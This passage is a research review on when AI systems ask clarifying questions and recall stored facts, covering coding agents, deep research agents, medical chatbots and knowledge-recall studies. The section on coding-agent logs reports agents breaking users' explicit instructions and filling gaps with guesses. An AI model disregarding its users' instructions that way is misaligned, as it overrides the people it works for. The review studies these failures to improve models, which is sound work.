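The timing of the questions also matters. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compares agents that ask a client all their questions before writing any code with agents that can keep asking while they work. Both models tested understood the requirements better and built better software when they asked everything first, even though problems often come to light during the work. The paper suggests that agents need to get better at updating their plans and existing code when a late answer changes an assumption.

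### Ten attempts with the same mistake

CLAIM, described earlier, uses disagreement between models to decide when to ask. ClarifyGPT instead compares several attempts by one model. It generates several programs from the same request, runs them on the same inputs, and asks the user about any differences in their behavior.

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) shows that a model's repeated attempts at a task often agree even when the instructions are ambiguous. In one task, the model had to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote programs that returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the task's tests required the largest whole number. The request allowed either reading, and the model's attempts gave no sign of this ambiguity.

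They call this *semantic collapse*. It is harmless if the model settles on the intended reading and *detrimental* if it settles on a wrong one, but an outside observer cannot tell which has happened.

Richter and Papadakis tested three models on versions of standard programming tasks that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Each model attempted each task ten times. On MBPP, a set of short beginner-level tasks, all ten programs behaved identically for 50% to 73% of the altered tasks, depending on the model and the type of alteration. All ten behaved identically and were wrong for 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, compared with 10% to 16% of tasks with the original descriptions.

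Disagreement became more common when the descriptions were incomplete, by a factor of 2.8 on average for Claude Sonnet 4.5. So disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that a request was clear.

More attempts help to a limited extent. Suppose that another reading would turn up with probability ε on each attempt. The chance that k attempts all miss it is (1 − ε)^k, and to keep this below some small value δ you need

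k ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε).

With δ at 5%, ten matching programs rule out only alternatives that would appear more than about 26% of the time. Ruling out those that would appear more than 1% of the time takes about 300 attempts. Richter and Papadakis estimate this would raise the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 378 MBPP tasks from $1.30 to $391.

Repeated attempts also can't reveal an interpretation that the model never produces. In 25 attempts per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced no correct solution for 48% of the ambiguous MBPP tasks, compared with 15% when the tasks had their original descriptions.

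Some of these failures have little to do with ambiguity. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, a model's answers were identical but wrong about as often with the original descriptions as with the incomplete ones, probably because the problems are hard. When a description contradicts itself, the tests accept only one resolution, though another may be just as reasonable. A careful programmer would still have asked which was meant, but the model's identical answers gave no sign that a question was needed.

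The researchers then ran ClarifyGPT's procedure with GPT-4.1-mini and a simulated user who knew the intended program. On ambiguous MBPP tasks, asking questions raised the share of correct programs from 36% to 51%, compared with 76% when the model was given the original descriptions. For 23% of the tasks, the model returned a wrong program without asking anything, because all its attempts agreed.

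Some of the questions the procedure did ask were about the wrong thing, because it can ask only about differences between the model's own programs. If two programs are based on the same basic misunderstanding but treat an empty list differently, it will ask about empty lists. The answer makes the programs agree without correcting the misunderstanding.

*CONTRA* reports that ClarifyGPT also asks many unnecessary questions, so checking for disagreement between programs can produce too many questions as well as too few. CONTRA's own method starts with possible questions, generates programs based on different answers to each one, and keeps a question only if its programs behave differently. This could work even when the model collapses to one reading, since the different answers push it towards readings it wouldn't have chosen by itself, but the model still has to think of the right question.

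### How often coding agents ask in practice

The experiments tested how agents handle deliberately incomplete requests. Records of real work show how often agents ask clarifying questions when requests haven't been altered.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it was writing. They objected to or corrected its work after about 46% of their prompts.

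Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable picture, based on 500,000 Claude Code sessions. It reports that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude also classified the reasons for its own stops:

- 35% were to offer a choice between approaches;
- 21% were to gather test results or other diagnostic information;
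- 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

Baumann and colleagues note that their rate is much lower than Anthropic's but don't explain why. The two groups of users differ, and the studies may also count clarification questions differently. *SWE-chat*'s example of a clarification stop is a call to Claude Code's built-in question tool, so its count may leave out questions that the agent wrote as ordinary text. Its sample is also unusual in that about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging software.

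Neither source shows whether the questions came at the right time, because nobody labelled which requests needed a question. A rate of 3% would be fine if the other 97% of turns needed no question. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, come closer to measuring the questions agents should have asked but didn't. In 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, they found 16,118 places where a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 27% of these, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. They traced 44% of the misreadings to a gap in the request that the agent had filled with a plausible guess. In one case, a developer who wanted separate pages asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that loads more items as the user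 scrolls.

These figures imply that gaps the agent filled in contributed to about 12% of the objections. This estimate is rough because a language model assigned the causes and agreed with human experts only 72% of the time. It also leaves out cases in which the developer fixed the code without objecting or never noticed the problem.

The most common complaint, at 38%, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and some of those instructions were to stop asking for confirmation. A prompt that makes agents ask more questions could therefore increase this kind of complaint while reducing another.

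### Research agents that answer a different question

A deep research agent searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. The user may wait several minutes for the report and spend much longer reading it, so an early misunderstanding can waste a lot of their time.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first examined what people leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers used such an agent for two weeks and rewrote their questions when the answers disappointed them. In 176 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. Of these first questions, 45% lacked a limit such as a place, period or population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer.

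The team then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing tests and gave the incomplete questions to three agents. Nothing in the prompts suggested that a question might be incomplete. The researchers recorded whether an agent was *unaware* of the gap, noticed it and *assumed* something, or *asked* the user without answering. The table shows the results on one test, ResearchQA, with all three kinds of information removed. A judge model scored each answer on how well it met the needs expressed in the original question.

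| | Unaware | Assumed | Asked | Score with the complete question | Score after the removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 87.2% | 12.6% | 0.2% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 92.8% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 74.3% | 7.6% | 18.1% | 0.61 | 0.22 |

GPT-5.4 asked for clarification most often, and how often it asked depended on how much was missing. On ResearchQA, it never asked when only a preference was missing, and it asked in 1.7% of cases when only the scope was missing. The study doesn't report how often the agents asked when the questions were complete, so we don't know how selectively they asked.

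Scores dropped sharply because the reports were about the wrong subject, but that doesn't mean the reports were false. For the two agents that cited sources, the share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly. One original question asked about using the drug tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs. Checking its citations would not have revealed the mistake, but its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

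Missing words don't always matter. When the researchers replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent" in a question about purifying biogas, DR Tulu still discussed both substances because the rest of the question pointed to them clearly enough, and its score went up. But in the tonsillectomy question, the agent could not have worked out which kind of bleeding the user meant, however long it reasoned.

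In three of the four conditions, answers lost more quality when the agent stated its assumptions than when it didn't notice the gap. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious, and that the gaps they overlook may be easier to fill correctly. Stated assumptions also help the user in a way the scores don't measure, by making it clear at once that the report is about the wrong kind of bleeding.

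The user can then make a correction, but not always by replying. The version of DR Tulu that the three researchers used didn't support follow-up messages, so they had to submit each correction as a new question and wait for another report. Prompting an agent to ask clarifying questions is of little use in such a product until the user can answer them.

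## Medical consultations in which the patient leaves things out

A coding agent can often find a missing detail in the files, but a medical chatbot usually can't look up whether a pain started suddenly. It depends on the patient to mention it, and the patient may not realise that it matters. The chatbot therefore needs enough medical knowledge to tell which facts to ask for. Instructing it to ask questions can get those facts from the patient, but doesn't supply the medical knowledge.

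### Exam cases with the details held back

Medical exam questions usually describe a patient in full and ask for a diagnosis or treatment. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned such questions into consultations by splitting each case in two. A model playing the doctor received the patient's age, gender and main complaint, along with the exam question and its possible answers. A simulated patient held the rest of the record as a list of separate facts. When the doctor asked something, the simulated patient replied with at most two facts that answered it, or said that the patient couldn't answer.

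In one case, a 40-year-old woman has trouble falling asleep, a poor appetite and tiredness, and the doctor must choose between four drugs. The hidden facts include that she feels increasingly hopeless, has lost 4 kilograms in a few weeks and drinks a glass of wine every night instead of eating dinner.

The simplest prompt told the doctor model to choose an answer if it was confident and otherwise to ask one specific question. Another version added a separate confidence step. The table shows the share of correct answers for two of the models on about 1,270 general exam cases and 140 dermatology cases.

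| | Full record | Opening only | No patient information | Told it could ask | With the confidence step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General cases** | | | | | |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.7% | 58.5% | 46.3% | 55.1% | 60.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.8% | 45.6% | 36.7% | 42.2% | 50.2% |
| **Dermatology cases** | | | | | |
| Llama-3-70B | 82.1% | 60.7% | 52.9% | 62.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.1% | 53.6% | 29.3% | 45.0% | 59.3% |

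On the general cases, both models scored 3.4 points lower when they could ask questions than when they had to answer from the opening alone. The paper reports an average relative drop of 11.3% across its models and concludes that simply prompting models to ask questions makes them less accurate. But GPT-4 did better on both sets of cases when it could ask, scoring 55.4% on the general cases and 73.6% on the dermatology cases.

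In most cases, the models didn't ask anything. When GPT-3.5 did ask, it often repeated itself or asked for things that weren't in the record. The researchers removed the repeated questions from its conversations and rewrote the rest as an ordinary paragraph. Its accuracy then rose by 5.7 points, which put it 2.3 points above its score with the opening information alone. So its questions had brought in useful information, but the model used that information poorly when it was scattered through a dialogue.

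The confidence step separates the decision to ask from the writing of the question:

1. The model rates its confidence on a five-point scale and gives a one-sentence reason. The prompt defines each point, so that "somewhat unconfident", for example, means the evidence supports more than one option.
2. A program repeats this three times and averages the ratings.
3. If the average is high enough, the model answers. Otherwise, another prompt tells it to ask about the most important missing feature, with its stated reason still in view.

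None of these prompts contains facts about the patient, so together they serve only as a detailed reminder. In one example, the model wrote as its reason that the patient hadn't mentioned any history of liver disease, then asked about yellowing skin, abdominal pain and dark urine. Writing a reason led to better questions but didn't make the model better at deciding when to ask.

*MediQ* highlights a 22.3% improvement from this method. An earlier version of the paper specifies that this is GPT-3.5's relative gain over its performance when it was merely told it could ask questions. In absolute terms, GPT-3.5 gained 8 percentage points on the general cases and about 14 on the dermatology cases.

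On the general cases, the confidence step recovered 45% of what GPT-3.5 had lost by seeing only the opening instead of the full record, and 9% of what Llama-3-70B had lost. The paper says its best system closed 51.2% of the gap, but its table doesn't reproduce that figure for either model on these cases. Llama's gain of 2.4 points over seeing only the opening is small enough to be chance. The researchers also picked the confidence threshold that worked best on the general cases, which probably inflates those results a little.

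Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how well a model asks questions. Llama-3-70B was right 46.3% of the time with no information about the patient, because it could often guess from the exam question and its options. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 30 billion parameters gets roughly 60% to 70% of MediQ's cases right from the opening alone.

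### The question that separates two diagnoses

In MediQ's prompts, the example question for the woman who couldn't sleep is "What time do you usually go to bed at night?" The simulated patient replies that she goes to bed early but can't fall asleep, which adds almost nothing to her original complaint. A question about her mood would have brought out the hopelessness.

A simpler case, adapted from one in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, shows what makes a question useful. A 35-year-old tells a chatbot that a finger hurts. Two possible causes are Raynaud's, in which blood vessels in the fingers narrow in the cold, and trigger finger, in which a tendon catches as the finger moves. The chatbot could ask either of these questions:

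- "Does the finger click or catch when you bend or straighten it?"
- "I'm sorry to hear that. Is the pain affecting your daily life?"

The effect of an answer on the diagnosis follows from Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the answer with trigger finger ÷ probability of the answer with Raynaud's)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two conditions are equally likely at first, and that 80% of people with trigger finger report catching, compared with 5% of people with Raynaud's. A "yes" to the first question multiplies the odds of trigger finger by 16, which raises its probability from 50% to 94%. If 60% of people in both groups say the pain affects their daily life, a "yes" to the second question leaves the probability at 50%.

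Both questions satisfy an instruction to ask before answering, but that instruction doesn't mention tendons. A patient who has never heard of trigger finger has no reason to mention the clicking either. The developer could add an instruction to ask about catching and colour changes whenever someone has finger pain, but that hint would help only with complaints the developer had thought of.

*MedClarify* (2026) describes a more general method and reports substantially better diagnoses. The model first lists candidate diagnoses, then looks for the question that would best reduce the uncertainty between them. The method still relies on the model's knowledge, because if the model doesn't list trigger finger as a candidate, it won't look for a question that would reveal it.

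The second question could matter a great deal if the patient were deciding whether to have surgery. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) therefore has examiners decide, before marking, which requests for information are essential in each case and which are merely useful. A model that doesn't make an essential request, or makes it too late to affect the decision, gets at most 2 out of 5 for asking questions, even if its other questions were relevant.

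The order of the questions can matter too. Huang, Zhang and colleagues built cases from diagnostic decision trees, in which each answer determines what to ask next. For instance, colour changes in the cold become relevant only after the patient has said that the pain is worst in the hand. Models that asked questions out of order gave less accurate final answers, even if they had collected every fact they needed.

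A model can also ask many questions without finding out much. *Note2Chat* (2026) told models to play a doctor, ask relevant follow-up questions and stop once they had enough information. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini averaged more than 27 turns per conversation but still missed most of the important findings in the patient's notes. The problem clearly wasn't a reluctance to ask, although some of the missed findings may not have been needed for the diagnosis, so the result doesn't prove that the questions were useless.

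### Five prompts and 13,917 people

Exam cases tend to be unusual, and simulated patients are unusually cooperative. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested prompts on people with symptoms of their own. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app described their symptoms to a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The app randomly assigned each person to one of five prompts:

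- **Base.** The model had to keep to health topics and list possible diagnoses, but the prompt didn't tell it to interview the user.
- **Fixed questions.** The model asked a standard set of questions that doctors learn in training, such as when the symptoms started and what makes them worse.
- **Flexible questions.** The model covered the same topics in its own words and could skip irrelevant ones.
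- **Own questions, with updates.** The model chose what to ask and gave a provisional list of diagnoses at every turn.
- **Own questions, without updates.** The model chose what to ask and gave its list only at the end.

The researchers later asked people what a health professional had diagnosed, and 1,228 reported a diagnosis. Doctors reviewed 517 of these cases and counted the chatbot's list as correct if the reported diagnosis was among its top five.

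All four interviewing prompts did significantly better than the base prompt, with accuracy 27.6% higher on average. The instruction to interview also changed how much the model asked. The accuracy result is the best evidence so far that such an instruction can help real users, because the comparison was randomised and measured whether the model reached the right diagnosis.

The choice of questions seems to have mattered less. The model was correct in 77.5% of cases with the two prompts based on doctors' standard questions, and in 72.1% with the two that let it choose what to ask. Breda and colleagues call these results comparable because the difference wasn't statistically significant. But the groups were small, and if the five prompts had similar numbers of reviewed cases, accuracy with the doctors' questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 percentage points lower to 14 points higher.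 The doctors' questions may therefore supply some knowledge that the model doesn't use when it chooses its own.

The comparison also leaves out people who gave up. Only 13,917 of the roughly 40,000 people who enrolled completed a conversation. If longer interviews drove away people with vague or complicated complaints, the remaining cases would have been easier to diagnose. Almost everyone who uses a symptom checker has left something out, so the study doesn't show how the same prompts would affect people with simple health questions, who may not need an interview.

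People seem willing to answer questions about their health. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, interviewed 33 people as they used chatbots for their own health questions. One early version of the team's chatbot had a system prompt that required it to ask 4 to 10 questions before answering, and participants valued being asked even though they had to wait. In a later test, 130 people rated a chatbot that asked for context as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored than ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash.

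That chatbot, called Wayfinding AI, had also received further training, so its ratings don't measure the effect of a prompt alone. It showed its best answer so far in a separate column, which may have made people more willing to wait. The study measured people's opinions, not whether the answers were right. In the earlier experiment on everyday decisions, questions also made people more willing to accept faulty recommendations, so a preference for a chatbot that asks questions is weak evidence that its advice is better.

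### When people relay the symptoms

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much gets lost when people have to describe a case themselves. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines or their own knowledge.

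| | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% of cases |
| Models talking to participants, at any point in the conversation | about 69% |
| Participants, in their final answers | under 34.5% |

The control group did better than the people who used chatbots, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Clarifying questions might prevent the fall from 95% to 69%. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. No group used a prompt that told the model to interview the user, so the study doesn't show how many of the missing details such a prompt could have recovered.

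The further fall, to under 34.5%, was larger and happened after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and people had trouble picking out the right ones. Prompting the model to ask better questions might have helped indirectly by shortening the list, but users would still have had to decide which suggestion to believe.

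Missing information does not explain every bad answer. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were acting out scenarios and may have described the symptoms less carefully than they would their own. The models are also from 2024. The study also gives a more general reason to be cautious about testing with simulated patients. The models did better with them than with the participants, and the two sets of results were only weakly related. A prompt that works well with MediQ's simulated patient might therefore help much less with someone who doesn't know which symptoms to mention.

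### Do newer models already know what to ask?

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and marking criteria written by doctors. One of its seven themes is context-seeking, which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) defines as noticing that important clinical details are missing and asking for them. As in HumanAgencyBench, the score is the share of available marks a model earns, not how often it asks.

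*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, describes context-seeking as still unreliable in the early results. Later that year, *Baichuan-M2* (2025) reported that a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan scored 55.8 on the context-seeking theme, the highest score in the paper's comparison. The same model did better on referring people for emergency care, where it scored 74.6.

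*Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports that the model improved on its predecessor most in seeking and using context, and that it scored 65.1 on HealthBench overall, ahead of GPT-5.2's 63.3. Baichuan credits the gains in context to training on medical consultations, in which the model learned to ask for missing history and risk factors.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar improvement in an ordinary chatbot. A panel of doctors compared replies from several models with replies that other doctors had written with unlimited time and internet access. GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, was less likely than the older models or the doctors to reply without asking for context it needed. OpenAI was evaluating its own product and doesn't say how large the difference was. Doctors writing a single reply may also ask fewer questions than they would in a consultation,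 where they can follow up easily.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists overall scores on HealthBench Professional, HealthBench's successor, of 48.1 for GPT-5.4, 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.7 for doctors. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, so the setup around a model can make a large difference. But these totals don't show how well a model asks for missing information, because they combine asking with everything else the test measures.

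One could conclude that strong models can already choose good questions and only need a prompt that gives them a chance to ask. The Fitbit study supports this for everyday complaints. Gemini 2.0 Flash, already an old model by the time the study ended, diagnosed people much better when the prompt made it conduct an interview, even when it had to choose the questions itself. Its lists of diagnoses were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, although the doctors couldn't ask their own questions. GPT-4's gains in MediQ also support this conclusion.

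Harder cases provide evidence against the view that models need only an opportunity to ask questions. Llama-3-70B answered 85% of MediQ's general cases correctly with the full record, so it had most of the medical knowledge it needed, but it recovered little of the missing information by asking questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini had more than enough opportunity to ask and still missed important findings. Newer models have replaced all three and may choose questions much better. A developer could test the view on these newer models by comparing their diagnoses when they are told to interview the patient with their diagnoses when they are also given a doctor's list of questions for each complaint. If the list no longer improved the diagnoses, the opportunity to ask would have been enough.

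## Facts a model has stored but does not produce

A model sometimes gets a simple factual question wrong even though the fact is stored in its weights, because the question doesn't lead the model to produce it.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a test meant to tell these cases apart. The test has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers asked each of 13 models every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, which produced about 4.5 million answers.

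### Storing a fact and recalling it

One of the paper's examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester.

The encoding test checks whether a model can reproduce a fact in a context like one it probably saw in training. The model gets the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the fact, and either continues it or answers a question about the missing fact. For Oasis, the passage might stop at "played their first gig at". One success is enough to pass. Thinking is off because the model might otherwise work out the venue from other facts it has stored about Manchester.

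The test for knowing a fact removes the passage and asks four questions. Two are direct, meaning that they follow the order of the source, such as "Where did Oasis play their first show?" The other two are reversed, such as "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" Each pair has one version close to Wikipedia's wording and one in everyday language. The model has to pass all four. (The last four of the ten questions are multiple-choice versions of these.)

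If g is the share of a model's gradable answers to a question that are correct, then a fact is:

- *encoded* if g > 0.5 on at least one of the two questions with the passage;
- *known* if g > 0.5 on all four questions without it.

Suppose a model completes the passage with "the Boardwalk" and answers both direct questions correctly, but names the wrong band when asked the reversed questions. It has encoded the fact but doesn't reliably recall it. If it answers all four questions correctly after thinking, the researchers count the fact as recalled with thinking; otherwise, they count a recall failure. If the model can neither complete the passage nor answer any of the questions, the fact is probably not in its weights.

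| | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but never recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 73.2% | 12.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
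| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25–33% of them (the paper also gives this range as 26–34%). In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall without it. It recovered fewer than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded, which suggests that thinking mostly retrieves stored answers rather than working out new ones.

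Larger models encoded more facts but weren't necessarily better at recalling them. The share of facts that were encoded but never recalled rose from 13% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 32% in the largest. GPT-5.2 encoded and recalled fewer facts than GPT-5, although it is newer.

Some of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes at least one of two questions, but as knowing it only if it passes four out of four. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, it would appear to have encoded 99% of the facts and to know only 66%. Questions about the same fact aren't independent, so this example exaggerates the effect. GPT-5 also failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17% of the facts it had encoded, so the reversed questions don't explain the whole gap. But a model that "doesn't know" a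 fact may have missed only one of the four questions, so it may still be able to produce the answer.

The passage also works as a hint. In another of the paper's examples, the passage names three members of the band Love and Money before the model has to name the bassist. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from the passage, but a model may still have guessed some of them.

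### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures were more common for obscure facts. The researchers compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth, using page views as a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
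| Recalled without thinking, if encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled with or without thinking, if encoded | 95.9% | 83.4% |

The model had stored almost as many obscure facts as popular ones, but was much worse at retrieving the obscure ones. Thinking helped most with the obscure facts, though the model was still worse at retrieving them.

Reversing a question also made recall harder for 12 of the 13 models. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reversed questions for 74%. Thinking narrowed this gap from 9 percentage points to 2. Earlier researchers called this problem the *reversal curse*, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B.

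When the researchers offered four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine models did better on the reversed ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the connection in both directions but have trouble producing the answer in one of them. Another possible explanation is that a list that includes Oasis lets the model recall where each band first played, which turns the reversed question back into a direct one.

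Either way, a user can take advantage of this only if they already have some possible answers in mind. For example, they would have to suspect that the band was Oasis before they could ask where Oasis first played.

### Right answers that a thousand attempts missed

A model can also store facts that its outputs don't show. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) examined three small models with public weights: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. It used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors.

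Researchers collected 1,000 answers to each question from the model and added the right one if it hadn't appeared. They then ranked the answers. Some rankings used only the model's outputs, such as how likely it was to generate each answer, or how likely it was to reply "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. Another used a simple classifier, trained on other questions, which reads the numbers inside the model as it processes an answer and estimates whether that answer is right.

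The score for a ranking is:

K = pairs with the right answer ranked above the wrong one / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma had a 76% chance of answering "BMW". The candidates included two acceptable answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one acceptable and one wrong answer. Ranking the candidates by how likely Gemma was to generate them put the acceptable answer above the wrong one in three pairs, so K was 3/8. The classifier ordered all eight pairs correctly and ranked "Volvo Buses" first, although Gemma hadn't produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

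On average, the classifier scored 40% higher than the best ranking based on outputs. This difference, a measure of hidden knowledge, was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions (7.2% by a stricter count), the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

These cases explain a minority of the failures. All 1,000 answers were wrong for 56% of the questions, and the classifier put the right answer first for only about one in six of those questions. It may also have ranked some answers first because they were plausible, without the model having stored the exact fact. This could be true of the Volvo example, since the question contains the word "Volvo".

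Asking again wouldn't reveal an answer the model almost never generates. Using the classifier to choose among the 1,000 answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if those answers had always included the correct one. Ordinary users can't read a model's internal numbers, so the experiment gives them no new way to prompt it.

### Giving the model the start of the answer

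People who can't quite remember a name sometimes recall it when they hear its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested a similar cue on 16 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They started the model's reply with the first token of the right answer, often just a few letters, and let the model continue.

The study used three sets of English trivia and search questions, excluding those with one-token answers because the cue would have been the whole answer. The cue corrected 22% to 49% of errors, depending on the model. For 13 of the 16 models, including the largest, it corrected 40% to 49%. It also made some right answers wrong, from 4% of them in one large model to 37% in the smallest.

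Other ways of starting the reply didn't have the same benefit. The table shows how much each one changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

| Start of the reply | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the right answer | +13.0 | +20.8 | +12.7 |
| "Given the question, my answer is:" | +0.8 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| First token of a plausible wrong answer | −14.6 | −8.0 | −8.3 |
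| Random token | −24.1 | −12.9 | −15.6 |

These figures include the roughly one-tenth of questions that have one-token answers, so the first row slightly overstates how well the cue works. The third row covers only questions for which the model had a plausible alternative.

The cue that worked came from the answer key, so it was a hint, and a fairly large one because the right answers averaged only three or four tokens. If someone tells you that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P", you might guess Paris without having known it.

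To find out how much of the improvement came from guessing, Sok and colleagues paired questions that called for the same type of answer. For each question, the model had to continue from the start of the correct answer and from the start of its partner's answer, as if from the "P" of Paris and the "L" of London. They matched the two starts for how likely the model was to choose them, and used only questions where the correct start wasn't among the model's likely choices. The four models they tested continued the correct start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

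So the models did have some knowledge of the answers they had failed to start. But the preference was modest, and they changed their original answers about as often after a wrong start as after a right one, so many of the corrections could still be informed guesses.

Other evidence also points to stored knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B made 16 step-by-step attempts at each problem it had gotten wrong. At least one attempt succeeded on 77% of the problems that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all the problems it had missed. With 16 attempts at each problem, some of these successes may have been luck.

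Sok and colleagues tested whether a model can find the right start itself. They had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and choose the answer it rated best. For two thirds of the questions, at least one of the resulting answers was correct. But the model usually rated its own wrong answer higher than the correct one, so the search helped little, about as much as a standard method for comparing several continuations. Sok and colleagues conclude that choosing the right start will need evidence from outside the model, such as a search result.

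### Does thinking help, and can a prompt produce it?

The most useful intervention in WikiProfile was thinking, which doesn't require anyone to know the answer beforehand. But the benefit seems to depend on how the developer trained the model. GPT-4.1 and the Gemma 3 models have no built-in thinking, so Calderon and colleagues prompted them to reason step by step. By the figures in their table, this recovered about a third of the facts that GPT-4.1 had encoded but did not otherwise produce, and about a fifth for Gemma 3 27B. Models with built-in thinking recovered 40% to 65%.

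Prompted reasoning made the three larger Gemma models more likely to get a question right at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to get it right consistently. A user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempt to trust. Built-in thinking generally made models right more often and more consistently. But these are different models, so their training to think may not be the only reason for the difference.

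Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested the instruction more directly. They added "think step-by-step" to factual questions for four models that already think before answering, including GPT-5.2. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across two sets of questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.9 points when they suppressed the built-in thinking of the three models with public weights.

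The instruction did help a little, so the models weren't already retrieving everything they could. Training helped more. When Ma and Hewitt rewarded one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, for correct answers to trivia questions, its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new questions from the same collection and from 30.7% to 34.9% on questions taken from Google searches. The trained model often reached the right answer sooner, but its reasoning wasn't noticeably better.

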